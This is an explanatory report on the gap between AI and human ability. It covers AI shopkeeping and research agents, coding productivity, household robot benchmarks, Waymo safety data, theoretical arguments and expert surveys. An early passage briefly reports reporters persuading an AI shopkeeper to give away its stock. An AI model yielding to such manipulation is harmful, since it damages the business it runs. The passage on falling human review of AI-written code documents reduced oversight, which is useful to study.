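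A second round, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The AI shopkeeper also got proper stock and customer records, a web browser and a rule that it must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Losses became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Because both the model and the procedures had changed, it is unclear how much each contributed, but Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to the procedures. People could still talk the newer models into bad deals. When The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock.

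AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, gives several models their own computers and a shared chat, sets them a goal and lets the public watch. In its first month, in spring 2025, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. That sum is hard to interpret because viewers could talk to the agents and help them, and there was no comparison group of people. The project is more useful for finding types of failure than for measuring ability. These early rounds also used models that are now well over a year old, and neither they nor Project Vend shows how well Astra would run a shop.

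### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of open-ended work, with a clearer standard. It took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when changes in a table of data make a model's predictions unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each, $3,000 for its own running costs, and rented chips for experiments. A researcher who had worked on each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

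The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but abandoned them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. In the work on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example".

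Neither agent was short of resources, since both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Other AI agents reviewed their work and identified many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and almost never started again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The trial therefore doesn't establish that AI can already judge research better than it can do research.

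The result calls for caution because it rests on two papers, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A fault in the software around the model also forced one agent to restart 14 times, losing part of its context each time, although the other agent restarted only five times and did little better. To check whether the software caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. It failed in similar ways, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon.

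The researchers could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited what the model would do in frontier AI research. That restriction doesn't show what the model could do without it. Opus 5 and Astra came out after the experiments, so they were not tested either. The models' engineering already works, so an advance in their judgement could quickly change the conclusion.

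### What happens to output

Clients still hire freelancers rather than simply replacing them with AI, which is what one would expect if the Remote Labor Index is roughly right. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, and one can't tell from budgets alone how much of the work AI did.

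The evidence is more detailed for programmers, who use AI heavily and leave records of everything they change. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

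Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use. As far as they could tell, the rise was real work, because the changes became larger and most of the gain did not come from longer hours. Stricter methods give smaller estimates of the average effect of adoption, about 14% and 18%, and the 18% could be due to chance. He and colleagues think these estimates understate an effect that grows over time.

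The company was close to an ideal place for AI, with no limits on how much its engineers could use. In METR's early 2025 trial, by contrast, experienced open-source programmers worked 19% slower when they used AI. Those programmers had older models and knew their projects very well. Even at the company, the gain was 44% in code collections started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could again be chance. Newer code also uses newer technology, so it isn't clear whether the code's age or its technology explains the larger gain.

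Human review did not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, though that measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later.

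*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend among 224 organisations that publish AI software. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, but the rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such AI tools were in use, so AI does not fully explain the low rate.

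Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) followed the work further, to finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One explanation is that much of the extra code is worth little. Another is that writing code is only part of producing a release. If coding takes a share $s$ of the total effort and AI makes it $k$ times as fast, while everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of

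$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

A rise of 180% means that $k$ is 2.8. Output then grows by 30% if $s$ is about 0.36, so the two figures are compatible with good code in a firm where coding is a little over a third of the job. In such a firm, an AI that wrote the same code instantly would raise releases by only 56%, unless it also took over some of the reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.

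## Robots and vehicles in the physical world

Most of the tests and jobs described so far took place on a computer. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both very well and without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent. How easy a task feels to a person is therefore poor evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

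### Why physical skills are hard for machines

Engineers most often blame a shortage of data. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but, as Stanford HAI points out, all robot training data requires either a physical robot doing a task or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), a competition in simulated housework, gave entrants 1,950 hours of demonstrations by people steering the robot. That is a large collection for robotics, but it equals about four months of one person's waking hours.

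Robots also have to act in real time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra steered a simulated robot through 14 chores that the team's own trained controller did badly. Astra first practised each chore and wrote itself instructions. It then achieved 64% of the goals on average, compared with 11% for the controller. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the team picked chores on which Astra had done better in trials or the controller had scored close to zero. The simulation also paused whenever Astra was thinking, so a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time. Even with these pauses, Astra struggled with pouring and other quick movements.

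The third difficulty is that physical errors are hard to undo. A programmer can run faulty code again, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again with the same glass, which makes it harder to learn by trial and error. Small errors also lead to larger ones. If a robot misses its grip and knocks over a cup, the cup may land in a position that never occurred in training, and recordings of successful work contain few examples of how to recover.

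### Where the 12% and the 89.4% come from

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of household tasks. The index's chapter traces both figures to simulations, so neither measures how robots perform in real homes. The index nevertheless describes the household tasks as real, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples.

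A method called EquAct achieved an average success rate of 89.4% on 18 RLBench tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. The tasks are short, such as picking up an object, stacking things or operating a simple mechanism.

The 12% figure comes from the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, held in 2025. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry. A simulated robot with wheels, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists had to complete 50 chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. The chores took 6.6 minutes on average and up to 14, and many involved moving between rooms and using both hands. The robot completed 12.4% of the attempts in full and, with partial credit, achieved about 26% of the goals. It was tested on the same chores it had trained on, with only details such as the starting positions changed.

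The two benchmarks differ mainly in the length and complexity of their tasks, and length alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a robot succeeds at 89.4% of short actions, never recovers from a failure, and needs $n$ actions for a chore. It finishes the chore with probability $0.894^{\,n}$, which is 33% for ten actions and about 12% for nineteen. The two scores came from different systems, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a robot can succeed at most individual actions and still finish only 12% of chores.

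### The scores of late 2026

The 12% figure was out of date by November 2026. The second challenge had 100 chores, including the original 50, in seven simulated homes, and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. The organisers ran the leading entries on hidden test cases. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), whose entry came second, list the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. The winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2% of the attempts, after scoring 7.6% the year before.

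Because half the chores were new, the runner-up's results on the original 50 give a fairer comparison between the years. Its system completed 38.1% of them on the public test cases, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. The success rate more than tripled in a year, despite the shorter time limit.

| Test | Who ran it | System | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated chores, 2025 | Organisers, hidden cases | Robot Learning Collective (winner) | 12.4% |
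| 100 simulated chores, 2026 | Organisers, hidden cases | The North Star (winner) | 48.2% |
| 100 simulated chores, 2026 | Organisers, hidden cases | Anyverse (fourth) | 32.0% |
| 100 simulated chores, 2026 | Developers, public cases | Anyverse's full system | 45.4% |
| 12 tabletop tasks, real robot | Developers | Anyverse's action model | 57.9% |
| 12 tabletop tasks, real robot | Developers of a competing model | π0.5 | 26.7% |

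Anyverse's results show why it matters who runs a test. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by the company and a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports 45.4% on the public cases, but the company's entry scored 32.0% on the official hidden test. The versions tested may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the developers' figure was inflated. The paper also has the best evidence here from a physical robot. Its model succeeded in 57.9% of trials on tasks such as storing objects and preparing food, about twice the rate of π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. But the developers chose the tasks and tested both models themselves.

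The remaining failures are partly due to unreliability. When He, Ye and colleagues took the best run for each test case from all their past evaluations, success rose to 79.5%, roughly double what any fixed version of their system achieved. Some version had therefore succeeded at least once in most of the cases. Larchenko and colleagues found that poor dexterity, such as failing to pick up or place an object accurately, was the most common cause of failure in their 2026 controller. The controller also performed badly after some small changes. On a bacon-cooking chore, its score fell from 76% of the goals in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten test cases, the tray was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in the demonstrations. The lower position probably contributed to the drop, though the other three cases failed too.

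### Demonstrations and deployments

Company videos often show robots doing more than these scores suggest. Rivière and Denain reviewed such claims task by task for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), asking how reliable and fast each robot was and whether it could cope with new objects and places. They found that most demonstrations used robots trained for a specific task in a specific setting. Physical Intelligence, for example, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key but gave no evidence that it could open a different lock. The evidence for folding laundry was better. The company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its newer model also folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home.

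Commercial use is stronger evidence of a robot's ability than a video, though often of a narrower skill. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a reported acceptance rate of 99%. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stores thousands of kinds of goods, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, but the companies had not published measurements to confirm this. The two reviewers found no robot that could assemble flat-pack furniture it had not been trained to build, and none, apart from specialised kitchen machines, that had made a pasta dish or a salad.

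### Waymo's crash rate

Robots have done better on the road. By late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis in American cities, which made around 450,000 trips a week, according to Stanford HAI. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Their study covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and used police records to estimate human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

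Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes per mile than human drivers that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Their rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than the human rate (95% interval: 87% to 99%), and their rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 92% lower. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

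Waymo supplied both the study's researchers and its mileage data. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so the human injury rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes. An error in that estimate is unlikely to reverse the result, because even if the true human rate at junctions were half the estimated rate, Waymo's would still be 92% lower. The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, since it includes only 56.7 million and there is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat. The study covers only the kinds of road on which Waymo chose to operate. Stanford HAI notes that driverless services have mostly run in places with good weather, with people off-site who can step in.

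### How a narrow task makes human-level performance possible

Some of those limits also help explain why the cars do so well. Waymo maps the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in detail before it opens a service. The car then mainly has to find its place on the map and track whatever moves or has changed. It doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar town from scratch, as a tourist in a hire car does.

The sensors also make the job easier. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and laser scanners that measure distance directly and cover every direction at once. Larchenko and colleagues found a similar benefit in their simulated kitchen. When Astra's software estimated positions from ordinary images, the robot missed objects by centimetres. When it used a depth camera, the position errors almost disappeared, although Astra's general intelligence was the same.

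Driving also demands less precision than handling objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course, but a robot reaching for a glass must be more accurate and must also control the force of its grip. A car that meets something confusing can usually slow down or stop. Warehouse operators simplify the robot's task by designing the building around it and having it call a person when it gets stuck.

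LeCun was therefore right that no car can drive itself everywhere, but his point concerns physical versatility, which is the range of physical tasks a machine can do, including tasks and places new to it. Competence at one task is how well the machine does that task under stated conditions. Waymo's cars have little versatility, since they can't load a suitcase or drive in most of the world's towns, but they had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets in the study.

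An average over many tasks can hide this kind of competence. Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 controller achieved 39% of the goals across all 100 chores, but at least 75% on 13 chores and none on eight. Judging whether a machine can do a particular job, including finding and striking a target, requires results for that job under the conditions in which the machine will work.

### Does physical skill belong in a measure of the mind?

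Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills out of their AGI score because including them would make the score partly reflect the quality of sensors and motors. That reason is sound, and the example of paralysis also supports their choice. A person who becomes paralysed loses nearly all physical skill, but nobody would conclude that she had lost half her mind.

But physical tasks require a great deal of thought. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, recognise a coffee machine it has never seen, guess where the owner keeps the cups and notice if the water tank is empty. A system that could explain all this in writing but not do it would lack an ability that most adults have. Leaving physical skill out of the score also makes it less useful for predicting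 effects on employment, since much paid work is manual.

The BEHAVIOR demonstrations help to show whether a robot's failures come from its controller or its body. People steered the same simulated robot through all 100 chores, 200 times each, so its body was adequate for the work. When an AI controller fails with that body, the cause must lie in what the controller perceives, plans or commands, much of which would count as cognition in a person. This is close to DeepMind's idea of giving people and machines the same tools. The organisers would still need to record how often human operators fail, because the demonstrations include only successful attempts.

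A reasonable solution is to report a separate score for control of a shared body alongside the scores for mental abilities. A paralysed person's score for body control could then be left blank without lowering their other scores, and a gain in mathematics couldn't hide a robot's failure to pick up a cup.

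## Arguments from theory about what is missing

Tests show what AI systems cannot yet do, but seldom why. Bigger data centres would close the gap between AI and human abilities if it came from a lack of computing power, but perhaps not if it came from the design of language models. Some theorists think no practical method could close the gap, and others think it has already closed.

### Brains and data centres

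Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything the brain does. He measured speed in floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) per second. His main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections, each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second.

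Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ below 10%. Physics gives some support for an upper limit of about that size. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle it takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules to erase one bit of information at body temperature. The brain can therefore erase at most

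$$\frac{20}{3\times10^{-21}}\approx 7\times10^{21}\ \text{bits a second}$$

If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more useful operations than the number of bits it can erase. Carlsmith finds this kind of reasoning persuasive but not conclusive.

Together with figures for AI training, his estimate supports the following argument:

1. With the right software, a computer doing $10^{15}$ operations a second could match the brain.
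2. Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain has done the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ operations.
3. Developers have already used more than that to train a single model.
4. Therefore a lack of computing power is not the main reason AI falls short of people.

| Brain or training run | Operations | Multiple of the central brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of a brain at $10^{13}$ a second | $10^{22}$ | 0.01 |
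| 30 years of a brain at $10^{15}$ a second | $10^{24}$ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | $2\times10^{25}$ | 20 |
| 30 years of a brain at $10^{17}$ a second | $10^{26}$ | 100 |
| Grok 4 | $5\times10^{26}$ | 500 |
| 30 years of a brain at $10^{21}$ a second | $10^{30}$ | 1,000,000 |

The training figures are estimates by Epoch AI, since companies rarely publish their own, and Epoch marks many of them as imprecise or speculative. In July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at a cost of about $490 million. Large runs have also become easier to repeat. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one data center could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. By Carlsmith's central figure, that is about as much computation as 400 human brains do in thirty years.

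The second premise leaves out evolution. Natural selection has shaped nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn starts with a structure that a language model lacks. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated that evolution's computation totaled about $10^{41}$ operations, or 200 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training. But the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, so what a child inherits must be mostly rules for growing and learning. Researchers might find equally good rules without repeating evolution's search.

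The brain estimate could also be much too low. At $10^{21}$ operations a second, thirty years of brain activity would take 2,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, even a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years.

A more serious weakness is that an operation in a brain and one in a data centre needn't produce the same amount of learning. GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, yet GPT-5 was more capable. If the brain learns far more efficiently than today's algorithms, a model can match its number of operations and still learn far less. Carlsmith adds the condition that someone must first create the right software, which he warns may be very hard. The comparison between brains and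 data centres makes it unlikely that hardware alone explains why Astra's weights keep nothing from last week's work, but the missing software could take far more computation to train.

### World models and unfamiliar cases

LeCun thinks human-level AI needs a different kind of software. He argues that planning requires predicting what each possible action would lead to, so a system that plans needs a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings change. In his view, text contains too little about the physical world to teach a system such a model, and a system that chooses one word after another isn't planning in this sense. He concludes that training language models on more text will not bring them to human level.

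Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed learning largely from video instead. His design predicts changes in an abstract description of the scene, because predicting every pixel of the next frame would waste effort on details such as leaves moving in the wind. Meta applied the idea in V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result is promising, but these movements are far simpler than housework.

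Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to how neural networks generalise. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he and Ernest Davis argued in 2019 that recognising statistical patterns is not enough to recombine familiar parts as reliably as people do when they deal with something new. In one of his early examples, a small network was trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it would answer 1110. Its training included no final 1s, and it had not learned the rule "copy every digit", which most people would pick up at once. Marcus concludes that developers should combine networks with programs that handle explicit rules.

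In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite newer evidence from a medical study in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the input. Such a model is probably using cues in the wording of the question rather than the patient's condition. A similar problem may explain why the simulated robot could no longer cook bacon in tests that mostly put the tray on a lower shelf.

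Both men have made predictions that one can check:

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: even a far larger GPT will never learn from text that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it | Failed. GPT-4 handled such questions easily in 2023 |
| LeCun, 2023: small errors make long answers go wrong exponentially, and only a redesign can fix this | Mostly failed. Models now produce long chains of reasoning and correct some of their own mistakes |
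| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Failed for mathematics and programming. Marcus was mainly concerned with comprehension and reliability, where progress has been slower |
| Marcus, December 2022: GPT-4 will still invent facts and reason unreliably | Held, and GPT-5 also earned no points for accurate recall |
| Marcus, May 2022: in 2029, AI will not be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Undecided, but no robot is close |

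LeCun's prediction about long answers uses the same arithmetic as the example of the robot, and likewise assumes that a model never recovers from an error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 10,000 tokens comes out right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption was wrong. Reasoning models notice some of their errors and go back, so they do far better than this at similar lengths.

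Most of the failed predictions were about questions a model can answer in text, while those that have held concern reliability and physical work. LeCun's broader claim, that a system can master language without mastering the physical world, therefore looks stronger than the examples he gave for it. Astra's trouble with pouring, even in a simulation that paused while Astra reasoned, fits this claim.

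The argument is hard to assess because the models it criticizes have changed. Frontier models now learn from images and from trial and error as well as text, and many write and run programs. Marcus regards this use of programs as support for the hybrid systems he has long recommended. He has a point, but Astra also played the ARC-AGI-3 games without writing code, and its success there is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that these models can't cope with rules they have never seen.

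*What General Intelligence Requires* defends the sceptics in another way, arguing that higher benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. The paper is right about the benchmarks. But if a requirement affects what a system can do, its defenders should be able to name a task that a system would fail without it. LeCun and Marcus did name such tasks, so some of their predictions could turn out wrong.

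### The intractability proof

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It offers a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that such learning is impossible in practice beyond simple cases.

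Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ the set of those a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ the number of bits needed to describe a situation, she succeeds when

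$$\Pr\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like. Random choice would be right 1% of the time, so she needs to be right only slightly more often. Her margin over chance, $\varepsilon(n)$, may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume, in her favour, that her data contain no errors, that she can use any present or future learning method, that a suitable program exists, and that she need not find it every time.

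The proof works by contradiction:

1. Take a source of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Computer scientists have already proved that finding out which is the case is intractable, on assumptions that nearly all of them accept.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a practical learning method.
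3. Give that method examples from the source, run it several times, and test the best program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, the answers are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
4. This would solve the intractable problem in a practical amount of time, so her method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call current systems "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because these too must work in an unlimited range of situations.

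Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples from an arbitrary source. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on other sources, such as one that scrambles each question with a secret code. The proof therefore shows only that no practical method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. A practical method may still be able to learn from human behaviour.

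He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, every step of the proof stays the same, yet computers learned to classify those photographs years ago. The reasoning would even imply that no machine can, in practice, learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

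To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since people follow the rules of chess and the grammar of their language. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that happened to suit photographs. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown it to be inevitable.

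Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Existing systems are also evidence against how van Rooij and colleagues apply it. They say that today's AI fails even their low standard, but language models continue human sentences far better than chance. This doesn't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but it makes "decoy" a strange word for systems with such wide abilities. Their standard also concerns resemblance to people, whereas most definitions of AGI concern performance, so a machine could meet those definitions even if it solved problems in ways no person would.

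In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems. They argue that human intelligence depends on processes too complex for any model to capture, and that people live in non-ergodic environments, where even a very long record of the past is not a reliable guide to the future. They conclude that no model could ever support human-level behaviour in such environments. But people manage there without exact predictions, so machines may not need them either. Waymo's cars, for example, drive among pedestrians whose next moves nobody can calculate.

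### The case that AGI is already here

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They reason that humans have it, although no human is free of error or good at everything. People also judge one another to be intelligent from conversation and problem-solving, without examining each other's brains. They argue that language models now provide the same kind of evidence, often more of it, and that denying them general intelligence holds them to a standard no person meets.

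Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Erika Johnson describes in a piece for their university. The first tier covers ordinary conversation and literacy. In a Turing test at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second tier requires olympiad medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people have made. Chen and colleagues place frontier models in the second tier.

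The comment is right that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. Nobody denies that a lawyer who is forgetful or can't draw has general intelligence. The comment also has a good answer to the objection that models keep no lasting memories. Henry Molaison, a patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, later scored above average on an intelligence test, and few people would say that he no longer had general intelligence. But he couldn't live on his own, so a person can be intelligent in this sense and still be unable to do most jobs. Similarly, the comment could be correct even if current AI still falls far short of people in useful ability.

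Critics have disputed different steps of the argument in published replies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the evidence, because benchmarks can reward narrow preparation and similar answers can come from different processes. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The models' and people's ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident ratings. This is a difference in ability as well as process, since judging well includes knowing when to withhold judgement. The researchers' wider list of shortcomings is now partly out of date. It includes poor reasoning over long tasks, where models have since improved a great deal, and reliance on people to set and check the work, which remains common.

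Other critics think Chen and colleagues' definition shifts. They start by defining their subject as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by saying that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence and that demanding a body reflects a bias towards humans. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds the charge of bias puzzling, because their own definition uses humans as the measure. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

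They are similarly lenient about world models, which they say require only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Astra met that standard in the maze game when it wrote a program to predict how the patrols would move. But LeCun wants a world model that works for a kitchen as well as a maze, and is fast enough to guide a hand.

### Ability, understanding and consciousness

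Some of the disagreement over the comment is about what counts as intelligence, not about ability. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but he needs it only to show that behaviour doesn't define intelligence. He thinks it also matters how a system produces its answers.

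Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have no better explanation of human behaviour than intelligence, whereas engineers designed language models to predict text, and that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do. But text prediction explains a model's correct proof only about as well as firing neurons explain a mathematician's. As Bergen himself points out, engineers know the training procedure but can't yet say in detail how a large model arrives at most of its answers. In Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio rejects functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what it does, and describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible.

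A system's mechanism matters for estimating the gap mainly because it helps predict what the system will do in cases nobody has tested. A look-up table has no answer to a question its makers left out, and a network trained to copy only even numbers makes mistakes on odd ones. Understanding, in this practical sense, would show up as success on unfamiliar cases, so hidden games and altered problems are better evidence of it than familiar questions.

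Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels anything, is a separate question from what it can do. The definitions of AGI used by Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind and OpenAI do not require consciousness, and neither a puzzle score nor a finished freelance project can detect it. A machine that kept a firm's accounts in good order for a year would have closed that part of the gap with human ability whether or not it felt anything.

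## Expert surveys and forecasts

Theorists have not settled whether current methods can produce human-level AI. Several organisations have surveyed much larger groups of researchers about when they expect it. The answers range from AGI already existing to AGI arriving at the end of the century. Much of this variation comes from differences in who answered, when they answered and how the question defined AGI.

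### Three surveys

The most quoted sceptical result comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of those who answered thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey was conducted for a report by a panel of 24 researchers and received 475 replies from the AAAI community. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% did corporate research and about a fifth were students. People could choose which topics to answer, and only a little over 55% took the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may represent considerably fewer than 475 people.

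The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's reasons, which include weak long-term planning and the lack of continual learning and human-like memory for particular events. The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches and specified no date. A researcher could therefore answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI within five years.

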